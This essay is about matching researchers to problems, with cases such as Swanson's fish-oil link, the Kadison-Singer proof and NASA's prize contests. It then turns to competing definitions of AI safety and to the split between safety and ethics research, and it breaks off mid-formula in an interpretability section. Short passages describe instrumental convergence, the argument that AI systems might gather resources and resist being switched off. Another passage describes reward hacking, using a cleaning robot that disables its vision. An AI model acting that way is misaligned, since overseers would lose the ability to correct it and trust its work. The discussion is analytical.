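Once C is worth more than about 410, the best matching is to assign every group to C. So people who think one problem matters far more than all the others have some reason not to worry much about which group suits which problem. But they need a real chance of solving it. If every group's chance on C were a tenth as high, all three together would produce only about 5, even with C worth 300. Spiegelman had this kind of worry about curing cancer in 1971.

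### Comparative advantage

Group 3 is four times as likely to solve B as C, but it should still work on C because group 1 can take B and would contribute less to C.

Economists call this comparative advantage. A group should take the work for which it gives up least compared with the other groups, even if it is better at something else or another group would do that work better. Suppose group 1 learns some new techniques and its chance of success on C rises from 0.05 to 0.12, which makes it better than group 3 at all three problems. If group 1 moves to C and group 3 takes B, together they produce 12 + 12 = 24. If group 1 stays on B and group 3 works on C, they produce 15 + 10 = 25. Moving from B to C loses 3 for group 1 but only 2 for group 3, so the weaker group should work on the hardest problem.

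A group can't work this out from its own row of the table. It also has to know what everyone else could do.

### The cost of moving

The calculation so far assumes that groups can change problems without extra work. In practice, somebody has to restate a problem before people with another toolkit can work on it. The best matching requires Groups 1 and 3 to leave the problems their tools suit best. If restating B and C for them reduces the total value by t, that matching is worth 32 − t. Once t is above 11.2, the groups would do better to stay with the problems their tools suit best than to make both moves.

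They might do even better by moving only one group. If group 1 joins group 3 on B, B yields 30 × [1 − 0.5 × 0.6] = 21 and group 2 adds 7 on A, for a total of 28. If each translation subtracts 6 from the total, moving both groups leaves 20, moving neither leaves 20.8, and moving only group 1 leaves 22.

The order of the moves also matters. If group 3 moves to C while group 1 is still on A, nobody is left on B and the total falls to 18.8. So group 3 would be wrong to move first, even if moving took no effort.

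### Why mismatches last

A funder who could see the whole table would know which groups to move, but researchers know their own row at best. A biologist may not know that suitable mathematics exists, and the mathematician who knows it may never have heard of the biologist's problem. Neither can easily find the other's work by searching, because they use different words for the same thing.

Even when a researcher with a problem meets one with a suitable tool, they may not recognise the connection. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, borrow an illustration from the social scientist Scott Page. We can describe a point by its horizontal and vertical positions, x and y, or by its distance r from a centre and its angle θ. With distance and angle, a circle around the centre is r = 5, but the straight line x = 5 becomes r = 5/cos θ.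 A person who knew only one system would find some shapes needlessly difficult.

The problem therefore needs a translator who knows both fields well enough to say which of its details matter. If the translator drops an important constraint, the other field may solve the wrong problem. Even if the translation is good, there may be nobody who can solve the problem.

Translators also get little credit. They have neither solved the problem nor invented a method, so both the field with the problem and the field with the tools may see nothing new in their work. Funding can be hard to get for similar reasons. Osnat KM, who worked on the history of science, recalls that many humanities funders found the research too scientific, while science funders barely noticed it. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with Bromham and colleagues' finding that interdisciplinary proposals are less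 likely to be funded. Researchers who change fields also tend to get fewer citations, so a young scientist may reasonably decide to leave translation to someone with tenure.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold narrows the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes so much that the skin turns white and numb. In the mid-1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a connection between two sets of medical articles. One set, of 25 articles, argued that fish oil changes the blood in certain ways, such as making it less viscous. The other, of 34 articles, suggested that similar changes might help people with Raynaud's. The sets had no articles in common, and neither mentioned the other. Nobody had published the conclusion that fish oil might help these patients.

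This is a very clear case of mutual ignorance. Whether it is also a case of unrealised value depends on whether fish oil works.

Three researchers at Albany Medical College soon reported a trial of fish oil in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon. Swanson cited it in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) as support for his claim that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported the full results. The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, then exposed them to cold and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks.

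The trial found a benefit only for patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no known underlying disease. Among those who had an attack during the first test, five of 11 on fish oil did not have one at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil. The paper reports a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives about 0.16, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six if fish oil had no effect.

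Later evidence has not settled whether fish oil helps some patients with Raynaud's a little or not at all. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 randomised trials, three of which tested essential fatty acids, the class of fats that includes those in fish oil. The review found no significant differences for any of the nutritional supplements, but it judged most of the trials to be poor.

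Computer scientists have since written programs that search for such hidden links, and several groups tested whether their programs could rediscover the fish-oil connection. Passing that test shows that a program can repeat Swanson's reasoning, but not that the reasoning leads to treatments that work.

Swanson's other well-known link, between magnesium deficiency and migraine, seems to have done better. According to a passage from Michael Nielsen's *Reinventing Discovery*, quoted in *The promise of connected science*, trials soon confirmed it. A few earlier papers had suggested the connection in passing, but nobody had collected the evidence and made the case. The same page also includes a good sceptical question: if scientists are missing so much, why aren't other people mining the literature and finding things too?

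One answer is that Swanson had unusual help in choosing where to look. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* notes that he had Raynaud's syndrome and often suffered from migraines. It argues that only a small share of possible pairs will lead to discoveries, and that many false links are likely to emerge. Suppose one suggested link in 200 is real, and finding it is worth the effort of 100 trials. Finding one would take 200 trials on average, twice the effort it is worth, so it would be reasonable to leave most of the suggestions untested.

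### A quantum problem that network theorists solved

In mathematics it is easier to tell whether a borrowed tool has worked. In 1959 Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer asked whether knowing everything about one part of a quantum system determines the state of the whole system, if that part includes as many quantities as anyone can measure together.

For twenty years, the only people working on the Kadison-Singer problem were specialists in C*-algebras, an abstract subject that few other mathematicians understand. Attempts to solve it within that subject failed for close to 40 years, according to Communications of the ACM. Adam Marcus, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava, who worked on networks and knew almost nothing about C*-algebras, solved it in 2013.

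They could do so because others had already restated the problem. Quanta Magazine's *‘Outsiders’ Crack 50-Year-Old Math Problem* (2015) describes the steps. In 1979 Joel Anderson showed that the problem was equivalent to one about breaking matrices, which are blocks of numbers, into simpler pieces. In the early 2000s Nik Weaver turned it into a question about dividing up a collection of vectors. In 2005 Peter Casazza, Janet Tremain and two co-authors showed that the problem was equivalent to the biggest unsolved problems in a dozen areas of mathematics and engineering.

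We can picture Weaver's vectors u₁, …, uₘ as arrows that together cover all directions equally. For every direction x of length 1,

|⟨x, u₁⟩|² + … + |⟨x, uₘ⟩|² = 1

where ⟨x, u⟩ measures how far the arrow u extends along x. Can we always divide the arrows into two groups so that neither gets nearly all of the total in any direction? We can't if a single arrow supplies the whole total in some direction, because it has to go into one group or the other. Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava (2013), in *Interlacing Families II*, proved that long arrows are the only obstacle. If no arrow has a squared length above δ, some division keeps each group's total, in every direction, at or below

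(1/√2 + √δ)²

When δ is 0.01, each group gets between 35% and 65% of the total in every direction. When δ is 0.0001, each gets between about 49% and 51%. The theorem guarantees that such a division exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

Spielman had been looking for ways to remove connections from a network while preserving its important features, and there is a natural way to turn a network into a collection of vectors. He learned of the link to the Kadison–Singer problem by chance in 2008, when he described his work to Gil Kalai, a colleague at Yale, who thought it resembled the problem. Weaver, meanwhile, had heard nothing about his own paper apart from a mention in Casazza's survey and a paper that doubted his approach, and he thought nobody had noticed it.

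The specialists also expected the wrong answer. Casazza told Quanta Magazine that everyone in his field was convinced the answer was negative, so nobody there was trying to prove it was positive. Spielman's group suspected a positive answer from their work on networks and ran millions of computer simulations without finding a counterexample.

The fifty years that the problem stayed with specialists were not necessarily wasted. Marcus says the outsiders could only try because the specialists had already removed the part of the difficulty that involved C*-algebras. He also says the same three people could not have solved it twenty years earlier, because so much of their work relied on computer experiments.

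The group also had no finished tool when it started. Spielman expected the problem to take a few weeks, but it took five years. The group spent the first four developing new techniques, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale professor Daniel Spielman receives Held Prize for influential mathematics proof*. When Marcus's fellowship ran out, he worked four days a week at a startup and went to Yale about once a week. Better matching might have led to a solution sooner, but nobody can say by how much.

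### Asking everyone at once

A company that doesn't know who has the right tool for a problem can publish the problem and offer a prize for a solution. InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly, began running such contests in 2001. Companies pay for its staff to help their scientists describe a problem in two or three pages that outsiders can understand, and anyone may send in a solution.

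Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems that 26 firms broadcast to a network of up to 80,000 scientists. The firms' own researchers had already tried and failed to solve most of them, in some cases for years. The firms accepted solutions to 49 of the 166 problems (29.5%). The study is especially useful because it includes the 117 that stayed unsolved.

The outsiders' work also took time, though the firms did not pay for most of it. Each problem attracted about ten submissions on average. In a survey, solvers reported spending about 112 hours on a winning submission and 33 on a losing one. If those averages hold for everyone, outsiders spent around 60,000 hours in total, or more than 1,200 for each solved problem, and most of those hours came from people who won nothing.

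The survey also asked solvers to rate the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This effect is small, and it is uncertain because only 39 of the 320 people in the analysis were winners. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out submissions by teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The firms may also have preferred solutions that looked different from their own failed attempts.

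Even a solid result would not mean that outsiders are generally better than experts. The analysis compares only people who thought they had something to offer, and a chemist with no idea how to solve a physics problem would not have worked on it. Jeppesen and Lakhani adjust for who chose to submit, but the adjustment is limited because they knew little about the people who didn't.

Most winners (72.5%) based their submissions at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. This suggests that much of what the firms needed already existed. But losing solvers reused earlier work about as often, so having an old solution to adapt did not guarantee that it would fit.

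### Solutions that stayed in the drawer

A match between problem and tool can also fail after somebody has solved the problem. Lifshitz-Assaf (2017), in *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, followed 98 scientists, engineers and other professionals at NASA from 2009 to 2012. During that time, NASA posted 14 of its important research problems on InnoCentive and two similar websites, offering prizes of $15,000 to $30,000. More than 3,000 people from 80 countries worked on them. NASA judged three problems solved, six partly solved and five unsolved.

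The most striking success was in predicting solar storms, which endanger astronauts. The best existing methods gave one or two hours' warning and were right about half the time. A semi-retired radio engineer in New Hampshire used data from ground-based radio equipment instead of satellites. His method gave eight hours' warning with 75% accuracy, and NASA measured 80% to 85% in its own tests.

NASA's usual methods produced no major advance on any of the 14 problems over the same period. The comparison is not quite fair, because NASA's ordinary projects take three to five years and the contests took months. The type of problem may also have mattered. The solved problems were the solar forecasts, a compact exercise machine and an algorithm for packing a medical kit, while the unsolved ones included protecting people from radiation and distinguishing Martian life from life carried from Earth.

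Managers then asked the research staff to make such contests part of their normal work and look for solutions elsewhere instead of always producing their own. Some were insulted because they had joined NASA to solve hard problems, and one scientist called the idea "quite a slap in the face". Others began to call themselves "solution seekers" and argued that it shouldn't matter where an answer came from.

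Over the next two years, 43% of the staff opened up their work and used what outsiders sent. Another 33% protected theirs, and most of the rest had little to do with the contests. Two-thirds of the protectors were less open about it, taking part in contests but offering only minor problems and ignoring the solutions. When Lifshitz-Assaf asked one laboratory head about a solution his lab had received, he could not remember where he had put it.

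Age, profession, seniority and success in finding solutions through the contests did not explain who welcomed them. People who had moved between projects, units or disciplines were more likely to respond well. The study covered only one part of one agency, and people who like new approaches may also move around more. Still, it suggests that getting a good solution from a contest does not necessarily win people over to contests.

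We can add their reluctance to the made-up example. Suppose people use outsiders' solutions to B and C only a fraction u of the time, but always use solutions from groups that stay where their tools work best. The best matching is then worth 7 + 25u. If u is less than about 0.55, this is below 20.8, and moving the groups gains nothing.

### Counting the transfers that failed

People who want researchers to share tools across fields usually cite successes, but counting only successes makes outsiders look far more useful than they are. In 1714, for example, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find a ship's longitude. Isaac Newton expected the answer to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, found it by building a better clock. The prize attracted many other proposals, and hardly anyone remembers the ones that failed.

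Failed transfers occasionally become famous. Catastrophe theory is a branch of mathematics that classifies how gradual changes in conditions can produce sudden jumps. In the 1970s Christopher Zeeman and others applied it to stock market crashes, prison riots and the moment when a frightened dog attacks. In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published a severe critique, which argued that many of these applications depended on vaguely defined quantities and weak evidence. The theory didn't explain much about riots, but the mathematics was sound, and physicists still use it to study patterns of focused light.

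Most failures get little attention. A physicist who gives up on a biology problem after six months will probably publish nothing. Studies that list the problems before anyone knows the outcome count the failures too, so InnoCentive's 29.5% solution rate and NASA's three full solutions out of 14 are more informative than stories like Kadison–Singer.

Those figures cover only the problems that firms chose to broadcast, which had to have clear tests of success and be ones the firms were willing to show to strangers. A question such as how a town loses trust in its banks would be hard to post on InnoCentive. The figures also don't show why the other problems went unsolved. Nobody may have had a tool that would work, or the right person may never have opened the email, and only the second is a mismatch that could have been fixed.

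## Whether AI safety is defined by a problem or a method

AI safety researchers would struggle to say what problem their whole field is trying to solve or how they would recognise a solution. They agree that they want to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but they disagree about which harms the field covers and whether it has methods of its own. Their answers help decide whether a sociologist who studies biased hiring software counts as a colleague.

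### Three definitions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ways of drawing the boundary:

- Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- Under the Catastrophic Conception, it belongs only if it concerns catastrophic harms from future systems, such as a system that escapes human control.
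- Under the Engineering Conception, it belongs to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as hazard analysis, to AI.

The Safety Conception and the Catastrophic Conception both define the field by a problem, but the catastrophic problem is much narrower. Research on how an AI system might escape human control belongs under both, whether it uses proofs, experiments or interviews. Work that applied the same experimental technique to a model of proteins to learn some biology would belong under neither. The Engineering Conception keeps the aim of reducing harm but separates projects that share this aim by the tools they use, so in that sense it defines the field by its method.

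Even under the Safety Conception, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research on whether anyone may legitimately exercise power through AI, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on how AI might improve political representation.

They think many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked but apply a narrower one in practice, which makes it the field's manifest concept rather than its operative one. They quote a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues that describes AI safety practitioners as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 people discussed at a meeting in May, has a different limit. It covers only technical research on general-purpose AI, leaving out policy research and narrow systems such as self-driving cars. A research agenda can limit its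 scope for convenience without denying that the rest is AI safety, but a funder who relied on this one would overlook the work of lawyers.

### Five hard cases

The three definitions classify plenty of work the same way, such as testing whether a powerful model can help someone build a weapon. The table shows five kinds of research they are more likely to classify differently.

| Research | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
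| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments that AI systems with many different goals would seek power | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Proposals to license developers who train models with very large amounts of computing power | Inside | Inside, if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe | Outside |
| Adversarial robustness: keeping a system reliable when someone tampers with its inputs | Inside | Inside only if it should help with future catastrophes | Inside |
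| Algorithmic bias | Mostly inside | Mostly outside | Inside if researchers treat it as a hazard to analyse |
| Interpretability with no safety use yet | Depends on the aim | Depends on the aim | Doubtful |

Philosophers call the argument about power "instrumental convergence." An AI system designed to cure a disease and one designed to make paperclips could both use more money and computers, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off. So systems with very different goals might have similar reasons to gather resources and resist control. People can assess this argument by examining its premises, without the tools of engineering. Licensing proposals are mostly work for lawyers, economists and political scientists.

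Another difficulty for the Engineering Conception is that software safety engineers, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), rely on humans having explicitly programmed the structure that controls a system. A language model learns most of its behaviour from data, so even people who want to engineer it safely need some methods that safety engineers do not yet have.

Adversarial robustness fits the Engineering Conception well. If a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car misread it, an engineer can identify the hazard, estimate how often it will occur and redesign the system. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the engineer has to argue that the lessons will carry over to more dangerous systems. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as avoiding unintended harm and connect it with environments without attackers, which would make the stickers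 a matter for AI security.

Research on bias usually aims to reduce harm, so the Safety Conception includes most of it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) mentions papers that found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English. These papers were published as ethics research, although the filters are a safety measure. If building a filter counts as AI safety, it seems that finding out whom it harms should too.

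Interpretability is the hardest case for the Safety Conception. Suppose two researchers work out how a small neural network adds numbers, one out of curiosity and the other because she hopes to detect deception in later systems. Under this conception, only the second researcher is doing AI safety, although the experiments are identical. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar complaint about the Catastrophic Conception, under which two papers could report much the same experiments and only the one that mentioned future systems would count. Their own definition has a milder version of this problem, since authors can state any aim they like in an introduction.

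### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

Before 2016, the best-known warnings about advanced AI came from people outside machine learning, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google Brain, found their work thought-provoking but wanted to stick for the time being to the kinds of systems that existed. In an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, he said that machine learning researchers had also written about things going wrong, but in scattered papers, often specific to one application. He saw room for a "middle space" between those papers and the outsiders' warnings.

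*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong, and illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

The designer may give the robot the wrong goal. If it earns a reward only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase on the way (a negative side effect). If it earns a reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision (reward hacking). Or the designer may know the right goal but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. The robot could avoid throwing away anyone's belongings by asking about every object, but nobody would want a robot that asked so often, so it has to learn from a few answers (scalable oversight). A robot with the right goal may also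 do harm because it has not learned enough. It may try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or clean an office with harsh chemicals that worked well in a factory (distributional shift).

The vase shows how this turned a general worry into a research task. Listing everything the robot should not break would take forever, so a designer might subtract a penalty for any change to the office. If R is the reward for the task, s₀ is the state of the office at the start and sₜ is its state at time t, the robot would maximise

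R − λ d(sₜ, s₀)

where d measures how different two states are and λ sets the size of the penalty. This robot would avoid the vase, but it would also resist changes that other people make. If someone put a cup of coffee on a desk, the robot could reduce its penalty by taking the cup away. The designer could instead compare sₜ with the state the office would be in if the robot had done nothing. The cup is there in both cases, so it costs nothing, while the broken vase still counts. But doing nothing can also be dangerous, for instance if the robot is already carrying a heavy box. A graduate student could try all this in a simulation without having any opinion about superintelligence.

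*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is an example of translation in the previous section's sense. The group that wrote it included people who knew both the worry about advanced AI and current machine learning techniques, and they proposed experiments for the problems they described. Olah (2016) announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, writing that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

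The translation also left out part of the original problem and some neighbouring ones. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, deliberate misuse, transparency and policy as related topics and called research on them urgent, but left it to others. Because they defined an accident by what the designer intended, they said little about harm that a designer expects and accepts.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the problems with real cases. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her, and the person supposed to take over was looking at a phone. Investigators criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and found that its managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. Although the crash looks like a technical problem about what a system should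 do when its supervisor is absent, a better objective function would not have made the managers check. The paper discusses too few cases to show how often accidents have such causes, but the cases do show that a list written for machine learning researchers will tend to contain the causes those researchers can fix.

### An engineering approach and a philosophical one

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later distinguished two approaches to the risks of machine learning. In the engineering approach, researchers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious or seem likely to get worse. In the philosophical approach, they think about the limiting case of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments that no current system could carry out.

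Engineers and philosophers may agree that a system with the wrong objective is dangerous, engineers because of social media recommendation systems and philosophers because of conceptual arguments such as Bostrom's. They disagree more about what to do next. Engineers may want to make self-driving cars handle unusual roads. Philosophers may expect more data to solve that problem, and they worry instead about whether a system will behave well in situations where humans could not show it the right answer even in principle.

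Steinhardt started out mostly on the engineering side but came to think that machine learning researchers greatly undervalue the philosophical approach, because systems have changed in kind as they have grown, so some important failures may not appear in any existing system. He also thought that philosophers undervalue data, since well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about later ones, and he found neither approach satisfactory.

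His contrast shows that both groups could join a field defined by a problem, such as preventing harm from AI or preventing catastrophe, and still disagree about whether a thought experiment is evidence.

### Problems that safety and ethics researchers share

The most disputed boundary is between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Several recent studies have measured how far apart the two are in published papers.

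The answer depends heavily on what researchers count as safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found by November 2023. Of the eight types of risk they sorted these into, noise and outliers in data were the most common, and undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on existential risk, was the least common. They conclude that AI safety has always been broader than existential risk and should be seen as part of technological safety. But they searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in many papers about classifying noisy data. They also left out online forums and most company research, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

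Silva and Oduro chose a narrower definition, centred on highly capable systems and catastrophic risk. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. By their count, safety grew from 34 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when it overtook ethics, which had 1,213. Of the 2,182 safety papers over the whole period, only 28 were mainly about subjects such as deception by AI systems, keeping control of them, or biological weapons. Interpretability alone accounted for 761. This is only limited evidence of neglect, since a paper on interpretability may ultimately be meant to address deception, and the count again leaves out work that was never presented at a conference.

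AI ethics and AI safety share problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from safety laboratories. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, but approached these problems differently. Ethics researchers, for instance, asked whether people could understand and challenge an automated decision about them, while safety researchers were more interested in monitoring and controlling the system. Both also studied how to teach human values to machines.

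The pair then had a language model score how much each paper discussed the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged" and only 59 as serious attempts to bridge the fields. The gap may be less deliberate than "disengaged" suggests, because a paper on classifying noisy images has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they initially agreed with the model only modestly (0.48 for one score and 0.38 for the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the later figures are not an independent check.

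About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the bridging papers dealt with robustness to noise or attacks, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Researchers seem to cross the boundary to discuss which values a system should have, but rarely to work together on its engineering.

### Different methods and separate teams

The methods differ more than the problems do. Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and evidence that each abstract mentioned:

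| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| A model's internal computations | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a system | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Almost all of these safety papers appeared at machine learning or language processing conferences, whose reviewers expect automated measurements, so the table partly reflects those expectations. Still, the safety researchers who publish there look very much like a community with shared methods, even though they usually describe their field by its aim. If their methods define them, those are the methods of machine learning, which do not appear in any of the three conceptions.

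Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of them. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, either safety or ethics. If the 1,233 authors who wrote only about safety and the 1,003 who wrote only about ethics had chosen co-authors at random from among themselves, about half of the collaborations would have been between two people in the same group.

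They also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. The gap is real, but the two groups are far from completely separate.

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the two groups. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration arises because some people have many co-authors. Just over half of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields in their papers. A single term could be enough for that, but the result suggests that more people know the other field's vocabulary than work with its members.

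These studies can't establish why the groups stay apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some of the tension comes more from the different disciplines the two fields draw on than from disagreement about values. The table of methods fits that idea. A computer scientist and a sociologist who both want to stop a chatbot from harming teenagers may still have trouble writing a paper together because their methods differ.

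### The argument for the wide definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field should adopt the Safety Conception in practice as well as in principle. They ask what purposes a definition should serve, without claiming to have discovered what AI safety really is. The two purposes they choose are explaining what unites the central research in AI safety and helping to reduce harm from AI.

On the first purpose, they argue that only the aim of reducing harm connects philosophical work on power-seeking with technical work on detecting unusual inputs. The Engineering Conception excludes the philosophical work. They say the Catastrophic Conception arbitrarily excludes much of the technical work, which consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. It also hides the fact that catastrophic and lesser harms can have the same cause. A language model can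 produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of its training data, so it would be strange for two separate fields to study them.

A supporter of the Catastrophic Conception can partly answer this by arguing that experiments on existing models may be the best available preparation for later ones, just as researchers test cancer drugs on mice without being mainly interested in the health of mice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this requires the extra assumption that the lessons will carry over. They expect only people who already accept the Catastrophic Conception to bother defending that assumption in their papers, so they think the definition would exclude others for no good reason.

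On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects and advisers purely by how much they would help to reduce harm from AI. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third considers only engineering methods. They conclude that the first community would probably reduce harm most. They add that under a narrow definition, a company could advertise its commitment to safety while ignoring whatever the definition left out.

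The comparison is of limited use because the best project in a large set is always at least as good as the best project in part of that set. A community that can identify the best project will therefore always do at least as well without restrictions. Real communities often can't identify it, and specialists may judge a narrow range of projects better than generalists judge a wide one. A definition also only determines which work belongs to the field, so researchers could adopt the Safety Conception and still choose their projects badly.

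The comparison also leaves out other fields, such as AI ethics, whose researchers can still study bias if AI safety researchers ignore it. In Silva and Oduro's sample, ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers while safety grew rapidly, so there is no sign that safety reduced the overall share of ethics. Ethics did fall to 4.2% of papers at the machine learning and language conferences in 2025, and Silva and Oduro think it has lost a great deal of political attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is therefore stronger for politics than for research, because a minister who consults "AI safety experts" probably won't also consult a second group.

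### Training and reviewing in so wide a field

Neither of the two purposes involves teaching students or judging papers, which are much of what a field does. The Safety Conception looks less attractive if we add them, because no degree course could teach machine learning, moral philosophy, law and interviewing to a professional standard, and few referees could judge papers in all four.

We can use the table of methods to estimate the cost for refereeing. Suppose that a conference assigns three referees at random, and that referees have used each method as often as papers in their field do. If a share q of them have used a paper's method, the chance that at least one referee knows it is

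1 − (1 − q)³

At a conference for safety researchers only, q is 0.376 for work on a model's internal computations, which gives a 76% chance. If safety and ethics researchers held a joint conference, with referees from each group in proportion to its papers in the sample, q would fall to about 0.14 and the chance to 37%. A study of people would have a 20% chance at the joint conference, compared with 3% among safety researchers and 28% among ethics researchers.

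The disadvantage would be smaller in practice because conferences do not assign referees at random. Roytburg and Miller suggest mixed review panels, and Xiang and colleagues found no penalty for wide-ranging papers in the interdisciplinary journals they studied. But an organiser who sends each paper to people who know its methods in effect divides the conference into smaller fields. Oncology has a similar division, in which surgeons and radiation specialists train separately but can still meet to discuss the same patient.

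Harding and Kirk-Giannini want more integration than that. They recommend publishing research on social and catastrophic harms in the same places, and say that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They also want funders to consider projects that never mention catastrophe. Funders could do that without changing how anyone trains researchers or referees papers, so it is the easiest of these proposals to try.

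### A separate field for catastrophic risk

Some researchers think a wide definition has already made the term "AI safety" less useful to them. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute recalls that people worried about human extinction adopted the term around 2015. In this account, they stretched it to cover problems such as self-driving car crashes, partly to make their concern respectable. This worked so well that some people who called themselves AI safety researchers did not work on extinction, and others popularised "AI existential safety" to recover the original meaning. This is one insider's memory, but people are unlikely to coin a second term if the first still lets them find each other.

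Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention in a broader field. They say that work on these risks would no longer have automatic priority but would still come first if it reduced harm more than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not.

Their answer assumes that a panel can compare the two kinds of work. Suppose one project would prevent 50 deaths from a faulty medical system, and another would slightly lower the chance of a disaster that kills ten million people. If the second project lowers that chance by one in 100,000, it saves 100 lives on average and should come first. If it lowers the chance by one in ten million, it saves one. Nobody can measure such a small probability, so two honest referees could easily disagree by that much. A cautious panel would probably choose the medical project every time, including the times when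 the other project would save more lives on average.

This is a good reason to give research on catastrophic risks some money and referees of its own. It is a weaker reason for a completely separate field, because researchers who study present and future harms often need the same experiments. A separate field would also still be defined by a problem. Its engineers and philosophers would have to referee one another's papers, and narrowing the problem would not settle how much a thought experiment should count.

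## Interpretability research: from a method to a set of problems

Interpretability accounted for more than a third of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. For years most researchers in this branch worked on a small family of techniques that they hoped would let them reverse-engineer whole networks. Since 2025 the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have instead chosen a safety problem first and then used whatever method works on it. Some researchers think these teams are giving up on reverse-engineering too early, and a result from October 2026 has encouraged these critics.

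### Looking inside a network

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through dozens of layers. Many of these numbers come from simple units called neurons. Anyone who runs the model can read every number, but nobody wrote the rules that connect them, because the model learned those rules from data. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers began by looking for a separate neuron for each concept, such as one active only when the text is about cats.

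They soon found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early model for recognising images, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. For several years their main explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's simplified example, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 mean "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons give only three pairs, but n neurons give

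n(n − 1) / 2

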